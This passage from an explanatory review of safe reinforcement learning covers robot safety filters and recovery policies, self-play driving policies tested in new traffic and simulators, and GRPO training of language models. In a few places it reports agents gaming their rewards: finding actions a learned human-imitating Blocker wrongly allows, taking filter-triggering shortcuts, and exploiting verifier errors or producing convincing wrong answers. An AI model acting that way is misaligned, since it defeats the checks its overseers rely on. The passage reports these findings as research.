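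On this full count, CPO caused far fewer falls than SafeExplorer on Ant, although it earned less than half as much reward. The budget methods also caused fewer falls on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer's advantage therefore depends on already having a recovery policy or using one for many tasks. An engineer could train the recovery policy in a simulator or use a conventional balance controller, which would spare the physical robot most of these falls. All three robots in the experiment were simulated, so the results don't show how well this would work.

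The recovery policy also has to be good. On Ant, it completed 70% to 91% of its rescues, compared with 97% to 100% on the other two robots. Two adaptations of earlier methods used the same recovery policy but attributed its results to the actions the agent had proposed. They fell more than 50,000 times on Ant, more often than PPO without any rescuer. SafeExplorer reached the performance target on Ant in all ten runs, while versions that didn't restrict imitation to successful rescues reached it in at most two.

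With an even weaker recovery policy, the simulated two-legged robot Walker2D fell about three times as many times as with PPO and failed to learn its task. A poor recovery policy takes control just when the robot is in difficulty, so the agent gets little practice in the situations that lead to falls. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

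### Falling back on a cautious policy

The second controller can also be a cautious version of the driver itself. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a policy that is safe but slow, called a *policy prior*, which they obtain from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent keeps control as long as

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s,a) < d

where t is the number of steps taken so far and d is the budget for the whole episode. Q is a forecast of the cost if the agent takes its proposed action and the cautious policy controls the machine afterwards. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has used 0.4 of it. If the discounted forecast is 0.5, the agent may go ahead. If it is 0.7, the cautious policy takes over.

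The forecast comes from several neural networks that predict how the machine will move. The program adds a penalty where their predictions differ, so unfamiliar actions score worse. At first, this makes the agent hand control to the cautious policy early. As the agent collects data, the predictions match more often and the cautious policy takes over less.

The agent trains on imagined trips that these networks generate. Each trip ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still earn. Because a takeover isn't treated as a crash, the agent learns to avoid it only where it can do better by itself without exceeding the budget. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to collect the data it needs to learn to act differently from the cautious policy.

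Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the budget. The proof's assumptions include that the cautious policy keeps to the budget when it controls the machine from the start of an episode, that the machine's motion is regular enough, and that the true motion lies within the model's range of plausible motions. Like the budget for the wheeled robot, this one limits an expected cost, so single collisions remain possible. But it applies throughout training, which a multiplier can't guarantee.

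The team tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, and its motors and the tracking system responded with a delay. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and learning continued on the car. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and never exceeded its cost limit. This is better evidence than the simulated robots provide that the method can limit crashes on a physical machine, but the course was small and the car already had a policy that could drive it.

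### A person who blocks mistakes

A person can watch the agent when nobody can write down a barrier or train a rescuer. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments with three Atari games, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first four and a half hours. When the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

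The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where they were not allowed to shoot their own defensive barriers. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Because the Blocker never stops checking, an agent that forgets a danger still can't act on the mistake.

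Road Runner was harder because the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, where there are many ways to die. The Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50, but that still meant about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames. As the agent learned, it reached situations unlike those the human had labelled, and it found actions that the Blocker wrongly allowed. A learning agent tends to find such mistakes if they lead to more reward.

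To reduce missed catastrophes, the team made the Blocker reject any action it rated as even moderately suspicious. This also blocks harmless actions, and too strict a setting would keep the agent from learning the game. All the catastrophes in the experiment could be avoided at the last moment. A human would need to understand the task much better to prevent crashes that become inevitable several seconds before they happen.

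The main obstacle is the human's time. If the Blocker needed 1,000 examples of a danger that occurs once an hour, someone would have to watch for 1,000 hours, and the examples would become rarer as the agent improved. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would take years of human time in some other Atari games. Fast physical machines are also a problem, because nobody can slow down a real car to give the supervisor time to react.

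### Crashes that happen only in a model

An agent can also rehearse dangerous actions in a learned model of its own motion. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach to learn the safety filter as well as the policy. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs some initial data from the machine and a definition of failure, such as a cart leaving its track. It then repeats the following steps:

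1. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. It trains a safety filter entirely on imagined attempts, without moving the real machine.
3. It trains the policy with the filter switched on, using imagined attempts and new data from the real machine.
4. It adds the new data to the old and trains the prediction networks again.

The filter divides actions into allowed and forbidden ones. For a cart that can be pushed left or right, it might forbid pushes to the right above 30% of full power. If the policy proposes a stronger push to the right, the filter reduces it to 30%.

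During its own training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the machine is safe and the prediction networks are sufficiently certain. If the machine fails or the prediction is too uncertain, the filter receives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, and the attempt ends. A separate, small penalty for restricting the policy keeps the filter from forbidding almost every action.

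One reason a model can predict crashes it has rarely seen is that the designer has already defined where failure begins. The model only has to predict whether the machine will get there, not the impact itself. Data from a cart in the middle of its track shows how a push changes its speed, and much of the same physics applies near the end. Where the networks have too little data, their predictions tend to differ, and the filter treats those regions like a failure. As the policy collects data up to the edge of the familiar region, the networks' predictions there become more certain, and the filter can let the cart go a little further.

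The method fails if all the networks agree on a wrong prediction. They learn from the same data, so they could all miss a patch of ice that looks like the rest of the floor, for example. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the filter protects the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate where its estimated uncertainty is low. The filter also doesn't protect against failures that the designer left out of the definition.

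Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the limit of its permitted range. In the other, a two-legged machine had to walk without breaking added safety constraints. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three comparison methods, including PPO with a multiplier, and the cart failed at most once per run. These counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection. Methods that couldn't use stored data got the same number of practice steps before their failures counted, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but the total number of failures also depends on how safely the first data can be collected.

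Keeping failures low reduced performance somewhat. The comparison method that used a learned model without any safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks. On the walking task, Dyna-SAuR reached about the same performance as PPO with a multiplier, then improved little. The walker's state consists of 17 numbers, compared with four for the cart, so its familiar region would have to grow in far more directions. Eisele and colleagues name this as a limitation.

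The filter also needed training on dangerous situations. The cart failed more often when the team started its imagined attempts only from ordinary situations, rather than favouring those that had previously led to failure or high rewards. Favouring those situations serves the same purpose as the restarts described in the previous section, but here the crashes happen in the learned model.

### What a rescued agent never finds out

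An agent that a safeguard always rescues may never learn what it was rescued from. This matters little if the safeguard stays on and works. Daneshmand and colleagues intend their recovery policy to be permanent, and on the Go1 it still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training.

The researchers also tested the agents with the recovery policy switched off to see what they had learned for themselves. On Ant, the agent trained with SafeExplorer fell an average of 90 times during the evaluation, compared with 939 for an agent trained with ordinary PPO, and earned about ten times as much reward. So it had learned to stay upright despite falling far less in training. Imitating successful rescues probably contributed most, since it shows the agent how to get out of a dangerous position. On the Go1, the agent earned less reward without the recovery policy than with it, so it still partly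 depended on being rescued.

Penalizing the agent for each intervention is a simpler way to discourage this dependence, but the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 when the filter blocks an action and would lose 1 in the crash that the filter prevents. A shortcut that gains 0.2 and triggers the filter once nets 0.1 while the filter works, so the agent will learn to take it. If the filter fails or someone removes it, the same shortcut loses 0.8. An engineer who plans to remove the filter should therefore set the intervention penalty closer to the crash penalty.

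A safeguard can also be too cautious. If a recovery policy always takes over at a tilt of 20 degrees, the agent never learns that it could have recovered from 30. Enlarging the permitted region lets the agent learn this but adds some risk. SafeExplorer enlarges the region on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent is ready. Dyna-SAuR enlarges it only as its predictions become more certain. This is safer, but the walking task suggests that it may stop the agent from exploring further.

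In a simulator, there is less reason to accept this loss of experience. Pfeiffer and colleagues let their robot continue after a crash because they wanted more crashes in the training data, even though they were also limiting the average number of crashes. An engineer can let an agent crash freely in simulation and add the safeguard when learning moves to the physical machine. It also makes sense to test the agent without its safeguard in the simulator, since the same test could destroy a real robot. How well the result applies to the real robot depends on how closely the simulated one resembles it.

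## Does caution learned in simulation hold in new traffic and on real machines?

A policy that rarely crashes in its own simulator may have learned to avoid danger in general, or only with the streets, drivers and steering it trained on. Researchers can find out which by changing the streets, the traffic or the machine and counting the crashes again.

### New streets in the same simulator

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their cars on 10,000 street scenes in the GPUDrive simulator and tested them on 10,000 others. In 13 of the test scenes, which had 27 cars in total, they also moved each car's goal to a point behind it.

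| | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| Unseen scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| 13 scenes, original goals | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Same 13 scenes, goals behind the cars | 53.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

The difference between 0.38% and 0.44% is small enough to be chance, so the cars had not simply memorised their training streets. Both rates are low partly because many cars start next to their goals and hardly have to move. Without these cars, the collision rate on the training scenes was 0.5%, or one collision in 200 nine-second trips. That is one collision every half hour of driving, which is also the researchers' own estimate.

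About 9% of the unseen scenes contained at least one failure, usually involving a single car. The worst scenes tended to have rare road layouts, such as roundabouts and tight corners, or crowded junctions where one car has to let another pass.

Goals behind the car were rare in the data too. Of the recorded road users, 0.7% made a U-turn and another 1.1% drove in reverse, mostly to pull out of a parking space. Most of the cars that failed in the altered scenes never reached their goals, but some hit another car or the road edge. These cars had avoided every collision in the same scenes with their original goals, so their caution depended partly on the manoeuvre being familiar. The test included only 27 cars, so its percentages are rough.

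Cornelisse and colleagues then continued training on the 13 altered scenes, and within 15 minutes every car reached its goal. This shows that the small network could represent a U-turn and had sufficient inputs, but lacked practice. Once someone has identified such a gap, a short period of training can close it.

However, the cars scored 100% on the same 13 scenes they had just practised on, and they could have done so by memorising 27 routes. To show that the cars had learned to turn around in general, the researchers would need to test them on new scenes with goals behind them. They would also need to repeat the original test, because further training on a narrow set of scenes can make a network forget what it learned earlier.

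### Traffic that drives differently

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a simulated car driven by Gigaflow's policy averaged 17.5 years, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. They cite a human average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States.

The two figures measure different things. In the long test, every other road user was a copy of the same policy. The team had also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, let the cars act more often than in training, and set every agent's reward weights to put safety first. Each car therefore met only careful partners that reacted much as it would have. The human figure leaves out minor crashes that nobody reports to the police.

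The same policy also drove in simulators whose traffic and maps were new to it. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty scenes in which another road user appeared in the space the car occupied. In four others, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way, and in the remaining two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, the team judged only five of the 187 collisions described earlier to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

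Five collisions in 44,097 scenes of about eight seconds each is one in roughly 20 hours of driving, compared with one in 17.5 years when the policy drove among copies of itself. Part of the difference comes from the scenes, which contain many merges and difficult turns, and the team found contributing causes such as erratic behaviour by other cars. Even so, the 17.5-year figure is little help in predicting how the policy would do among cars it doesn't control.

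Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested whether more self-play closes this gap. They selected 1,000 Waymo scenes with a lot of interaction and trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. At several points in training, they measured how often the policy caused a collision, first among copies of a self-play policy and then among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple set of rules that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead.

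The policy caused almost no collisions in self-play, where the other cars were copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars and did not improve steadily with training. A more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap. The rule-based cars are not especially aggressive, so the policy had probably come to rely on how its copies behave.

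The results look less severe in the benchmark's overall scores. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to arrive. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on how smooth and well centred the driving is. The table shows the average scores for the interactive scenes.

| Driver under test | Among self-play cars | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers |
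|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Imitation model | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| Self-play and rules combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

The self-play policy lost 22% of its score when rule-based cars replaced the self-play cars. But the rule-based planner, which had no training traffic to get used to, lost 17%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from harder traffic. In these scenes, the self-play policy stayed well ahead of the rule-based planner in every kind of traffic, although the planner did better in ordinary scenes. The combined driver follows the rule-based planner until all the planner's options would crash, leave the road or make no progress, then switches to the self-play policy.

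Gigaflow's results in Waymax seem to contradict the finding about collisions, since the traffic there also follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. But Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps, and its traffic was more varied, with random reward weights, noise and some cars that could not see others. Distelzweig and colleagues also chose the most difficult scenes, while Gigaflow's team used a broad sample. They credit Gigaflow's random reward weights, but their scaling experiment used fixed weights, so it doesn't test this explanation.

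Sisask and colleagues tested the Tartu cars in 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had evidently learned to work out with their copies who goes first. Human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait, so this habit could cause confusion or a crash in real traffic.

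More caution does not necessarily reduce collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with adjustable reward weights, like Gigaflow's, and tested an aggressive, a normal and a cautious version. When driving among rule-based cars, the aggressive version collided most often, but the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers suspect that hesitating in dense traffic causes dangerous situations.

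### Half an hour of human driving

One remedy is to show the policy how people drive. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes a method that needs very little of this data. The researchers first train a network to imitate 200 recorded drives of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They then train a new policy by self-play and add a penalty when it strays from the imitator:

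penalty = 0.075 × Σ h(a|s)·log( h(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The sum runs over all actions, and h(a|s) and π(a|s) are the probabilities that the imitator and the policy give to action a in state s. Suppose another car is approaching a junction, and the imitator would brake with 80% probability and drive on with 20%. The penalty is 0.10 if the policy brakes with 10% probability, 0.014 at 50%, and zero at 80%. The policy can still choose differently from a person if the reward outweighs the penalty.

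In traffic replayed from human drivers, the imitator completed only 37% of its trips without hitting anything or leaving the road, compared with 97% for the policy trained with its help. The policy evidently learned most of its skill from self-play, while the human data influenced which of several workable driving styles it adopted.

On 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed human traffic, the policy trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of trips, and adding human data reduced this to 0.7%. The collisions also became milder. The share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises considerably, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy also drove less hastily, taking 6.4 seconds per trip on average instead of 3.8.

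But the policy with human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of trips instead of 0.6%. The share of trips without any failure therefore hardly changed, at 96.7% for self-play alone and 96.8% with 30 minutes of human data. With 30 hours, it rose to 97.6%.

The variety of streets mattered even more than the human data. The next table shows how often the policy caused a collision in the 200 most interactive scenes, again with replayed human drivers as the surrounding traffic.

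| Street scenes used in self-play | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut the collision rate by a factor of more than ten, and after that it levelled off. A scene is only a map with the road users' starting positions and goals, which are much easier to collect than good human driving. Human data reduced the rate at every number of scenes, but it could not replace variety, and even with this data the policy trained on ten scenes caused a collision in more than a third of its trips.

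Replayed drivers are an imperfect substitute for people because they don't react. If the policy's car hesitates, a replayed driver behind it will drive into it. Such collisions are excluded here, since a collision counts against the policy only if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

The same study shows that a policy can also adapt too closely to recorded human driving. Policies trained only among replayed drivers, who never respond to other cars, caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of trips in that kind of traffic, fewer than any self-play policy. Among copies of themselves, which do respond, they caused collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of trips.

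### What imitation alone leaves out

A policy could also learn entirely from human recordings, without any crashes. But people avoid danger, so their recordings rarely show how to get out of it, a drawback Gandhi and colleagues saw for their drone. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, describe many safety-critical interactions as vanishingly rare in human driving logs. Self-play produces them constantly, especially while the cars still drive badly.

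Small mistakes make the gap worse. Suppose an imitator makes ten decisions per second, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake that puts it in a situation no human driver in the data faced. Over one minute, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. After that, it has no example to follow, so further mistakes become more likely. More recordings of good driving do little to help, because those drivers didn't make the imitator's mistakes.

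The human-data study tested SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of recorded driving and then fine-tuned in a simulator to stay close to those recordings. Among replayed human drivers, SMART caused collisions in 1.6% of trips, a lower rate than plain self-play. When it controlled all the cars, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 1.0% for plain self-play. SMART does well when the other cars follow recorded paths, but it has never learned to handle the mistakes of other imitators.

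Rowe and colleagues compared the two approaches for policies that drive from camera images. Trial and error with a large image network would take too much computing, so they trained the policy in stages:

1. A small "teacher" network learns to drive by self-play, as in Gigaflow, and receives the exact positions of the other road users.
2. A larger "student" network sees only simple rendered images, in which cars are plain boxes. The student controls every car in the scene, and the teacher shows it what to do in each situation that results.
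3. The researchers retrain the part of the student that interprets images, so that it can handle real camera pictures. The part that plans the route stays the same.

In the second stage, the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes, because they determine which situations it sees. The researchers then used HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic camera views, to compare the student with the same type of network trained on human driving.

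| Difficulty in HUGSIM | Trained on human driving | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Overall | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play scored higher overall because of its large lead in the medium scenes, but the imitator did better in the extreme scenes, where experience of danger should help most. A simpler type of planner gained more from self-play overall, rising from 20.7 to 33.2, but it too scored slightly lower in the extreme scenes. These scores combine several aspects of driving and don't count crashes separately. The self-play student also trained mostly on images of boxes, which may have lowered its score in the hardest scenes. The results show that self-play can match or beat imitation without copying any human routes, but they don't show that it handles emergencies better.

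### Another simulator, another car

Moving a policy to a different simulator changes how the car responds to its controls and the traffic around it. Sisask and colleagues moved their cars from simulated Tartu to CARLA. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on the three sets of routes, while Gigaflow's had scored between 92 and 99.

Reckless driving explains little of this difference. The Tartu policy that collided less had fewer collisions with vehicles than Gigaflow's policy on one set of routes and slightly more on the other two. It lost most of its points for running red lights and stop signs, leaving its route and getting stuck. Some cars got stuck after pulling out to pass another vehicle and meeting an oncoming one, because both drivers braked in time but neither then made way for the other.

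In Waymax, by contrast, the two Tartu policies collided much more often than Gigaflow's, in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes compared with 0.43%. Many of the failures that Sisask and colleagues inspected came from misjudging space, such as driving too close to the road edge or leaving too little room when passing. The policy with the 2.2% rate had experienced only 57 years of driving in training, compared with 630 for the other and 9,500 for Gigaflow's. Its network design evidently made up for having less experience than the other Tartu policy.

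The policies could drive in CARLA only because the researchers had randomized how cars in the Tartu simulator responded to commands. For each car, the simulator multiplies the policy's steering commands by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which stays the same for that car, and does the same with acceleration. A command for ten degrees of steering may produce anything from nine to eleven, and the policy's inputs don't include the factor. CARLA doesn't let a policy set steering and acceleration directly, and its cars respond in more complicated ways. Policies trained without the random factors steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

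A policy trained on only one car, which always responds exactly as commanded, can plan a bend precisely and never needs to correct its course. If the response varies from car to car during training, the policy has to keep checking where the car is going and adjust. This habit also helps with a car whose response differs in a way the researchers never simulated, as long as the difference is not too large.

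### From the simulator to a physical machine

A physical machine differs from its simulated version in at least four ways that can turn a safe action into a crash.

A robot can learn to push off in a way that works only on its simulator's slightly soft floor, and then slip or bounce on real carpet or gravel.

*Friction.* The maximum speed at which a car can take a bend of radius R is √(μ·g·R), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the tyres grip. In the ten-metre bend described earlier, the limit is 36 km/h when μ is 1, but about 20 km/h on packed snow, where μ is perhaps 0.3.

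A real machine responds with a delay because it needs time to process its sensor data and move its actuators. The car in the earlier braking example, driving at 15 metres per second, needed 18.75 metres to stop. If it brakes exactly that far from the lorry but the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, it travels 3 metres before it starts to slow and hits the lorry at 6 metres per second.

A real car has to estimate the positions and speeds that most of these policies receive directly, and its sensors cannot see behind a wall. Missing information caused a problem even in the CARLA simulator, which represents each light pole as a box that extends over the lane. Sisask and colleagues therefore left the poles out of the policy's inputs, and the car occasionally drove into one.

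Engineers could measure each of these properties and improve the simulator, but they can't remove every error, and properties such as friction change with the weather. They therefore often vary the simulator instead, a technique called *domain randomisation*. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of properties ξ at random, such as friction, mass, delay and sensor noise. Training then aims for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

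maximise the average of J(π, ξ) over random ξ

Here J(π, ξ) is the return of policy π in a simulator with properties ξ.

The friction in the Tartu simulator shows how this produces caution. Each car's friction coefficient, μ, is a random number between 0.7 and 1.3, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. At 30 km/h, about 1% of the cars would slide in a ten-metre bend. At 36 km/h, which the average car can just manage, about half would. Since the policy can't adjust its speed to each car's μ, it gets the best average return by slowing down to nearly 30 km/h, as long as running wide reduces the return more than the lost time does. If the simulator gave every car a μ of 1, the policy could learn to drive at 36 km/h and would slide on any slightly slippery road.

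A policy with a memory could do better by adjusting its speed based on how the car responded to its last few commands. One of the two Tartu policies has such a memory. The other receives only the current situation as input, so it can react to a slide as it happens but can't take it into account afterward.

Randomisation covers only what the designer thought of varying, and only within the chosen range. The Tartu cars, for example, would still slide on snow. Widening the range to include snow might make a policy that can't tell snow from dry asphalt drive slowly around every bend. Because training maximises average reward, the policy may also accept crashes under a rare combination of properties if avoiding them would reduce reward too much under other conditions.

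Sisask and colleagues have not yet put their policy in a real car. They consider its collision rate too high and say it first needs training with hidden objects and detection errors, because so far it has always known exactly where everything is. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation, and say nobody can make claims about such policies on real roads until someone transfers them there. The human-data study also leaves this question open, and there is no count of real collisions for any of these driving policies.

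### How much the physical trials can prove

Success rates are available for some of the smaller machines described earlier. The REFLEX drone recovered from 19 of 22 impacts at about 5 metres per second, and the robot on collapsing floors retreated in over 80% of trials on three of four floors. The robot dog trained with soft obstacles avoided hanging boards in four of five trials. The board it hit hung 3 centimetres higher than the lowest ones it had passed under in simulation. The CBF-RL humanoid has no success rate.

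These results show that lessons from simulated failures can carry over to a physical robot, but there were too few trials to establish that the failure rate is low. Three failures in 22 trials are consistent with a true failure rate between about 3% and 35%. The same robot dog also got past the ground obstacles in all five trials, but a robot that fails 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that.

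Showing that a car is safe takes far more evidence because people crash so rarely. If a car drives a given distance without crashing, we can be 95% confident that its true crash rate is below three per that distance. To show that it crashes no more often than the human average of once per 829,000 kilometres, it would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash. Gigaflow simulates that distance in about 20 minutes. A single real car averaging 40 km/h would need seven years of driving day and night, so early road tests have to rely on more frequent events, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over.

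## What do failed attempts teach language-model agents?

Language models also learn by trial and error. A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and reinforcement learning treats every token as an action. An attempt fails if the final answer is wrong, the code doesn't pass its tests, or a computer task is left unfinished. A program called a *verifier* checks the result and issues the reward.

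The verifier can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the check for an agent that uses software tools. The agent receives a request, calls a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. At the end, the verifier tests whether the outcome satisfies the request and the rules of the environment. An agent can take far more actions between a mistake and its penalty than in driving. A model that misreads a number in the third line of a solution may write thousands more tokens before it receives any reward.

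### Eight attempts at one problem

PPO needs a value function to judge whether an attempt went better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024), does without one. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the forecast. The advantage of attempt i is

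Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a failed solution has nine correct lines and one mistake, training penalizes all ten. Over many attempts, the correct lines also appear in successful solutions, which offsets the penalty.

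| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail, each one's reward equals the average, so the standard deviation is zero. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) then sets every advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts, even though running them took compute.

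At the other end of the table, a single failure among seven successes has a large effect. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy rose during training, most advantages shrank towards zero, while those of the few remaining failures became increasingly negative. Giving rare mistakes more weight is usually useful, but it also magnifies the verifier's errors. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the verifier rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

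*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how much verifier errors matter by falsifying verdicts at random during training on programming tasks. When the verifier misjudged 5% of correct and 5% of incorrect programs, the model's best average score on the tests was 0.892. At 30% it was 0.869, and at 50% it was 0.781. Verdicts that are wrong half the time carry no information, so most of the model's score evidently came from something other than the verdicts. Raising the error rate from 5% to 30% removed about a fifth of the model's gain over its score at 50%. The results come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Real verifiers also tend to repeat the same mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit, unlike the random errors tested here.

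### Which problems are worth attempting

A group teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10% or 90%, and only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. To get such mixed results, developers need problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always, and they have to replace them as the model improves. Zhuang and colleagues similarly raised the boxes as their climbing robots got better.

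Problems that are too hard can waste a large part of the computing time. In a training run described in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each problem. It failed all 16 on nearly 45% of problems early in training, and on about 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that those problems held the model back, because a weaker model will fail more problems completely.

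Problems that have become too easy are also wasteful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the share of uninformative groups rises towards one as the model masters its problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and draws new ones. Like Gigaflow's filter, this concentrates training on informative data, but it doesn't help the model learn from problems it never solves.

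Another remedy is to stop comparing attempts with each other. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group did. If all eight attempts fail, the update makes all eight answers less likely. The paper proves that, on average, a small such update raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. The effect is proportional to q⁷, where q is the probability of failure. This factor is 0.93 at a success rate of 1% and 0.008 at 50%, so the all-fail groups matter most on the hardest problems. The proof covers one small step and doesn't show how many steps the model needs to find a solution.

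Partial credit can also separate the attempts, but *CoRPO* (2025) warns that it may reward failure. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, seven score −0.9, and one scores −0.5 because it looks more convincing. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven failures. GRPO only compares each attempt's score with the others in its group, so the model learns to produce more convincing wrong answers.

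### Training on wrong answers alone

GRPO normally learns from successes and failures together, so its results don't show what each contributes. To separate them, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight attempts per problem. One version used only correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another used only wrong answers, with a reward of −1.

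*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on how varied the attempts are, because a model that repeats the same mistake 256 times doesn't solve the problem. The table gives pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on the much harder problems of the AIME 2025 competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
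|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, correct answers at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, training only on wrong answers, with no reward for correct ones, raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, almost as much as GRPO. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers. Training only on correct answers narrowed the model's output to a few solutions, and with 256 attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so each accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

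Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at single tokens. Suppose the model is about to write the next number in a solution. It gives 60% to a wrong number, 30% to the correct one and 10% to another wrong one. It writes the first and fails. The update changes the score behind each probability as follows:

- the number it wrote: −0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.24
- the correct number: +0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18
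- the other wrong number: +0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06

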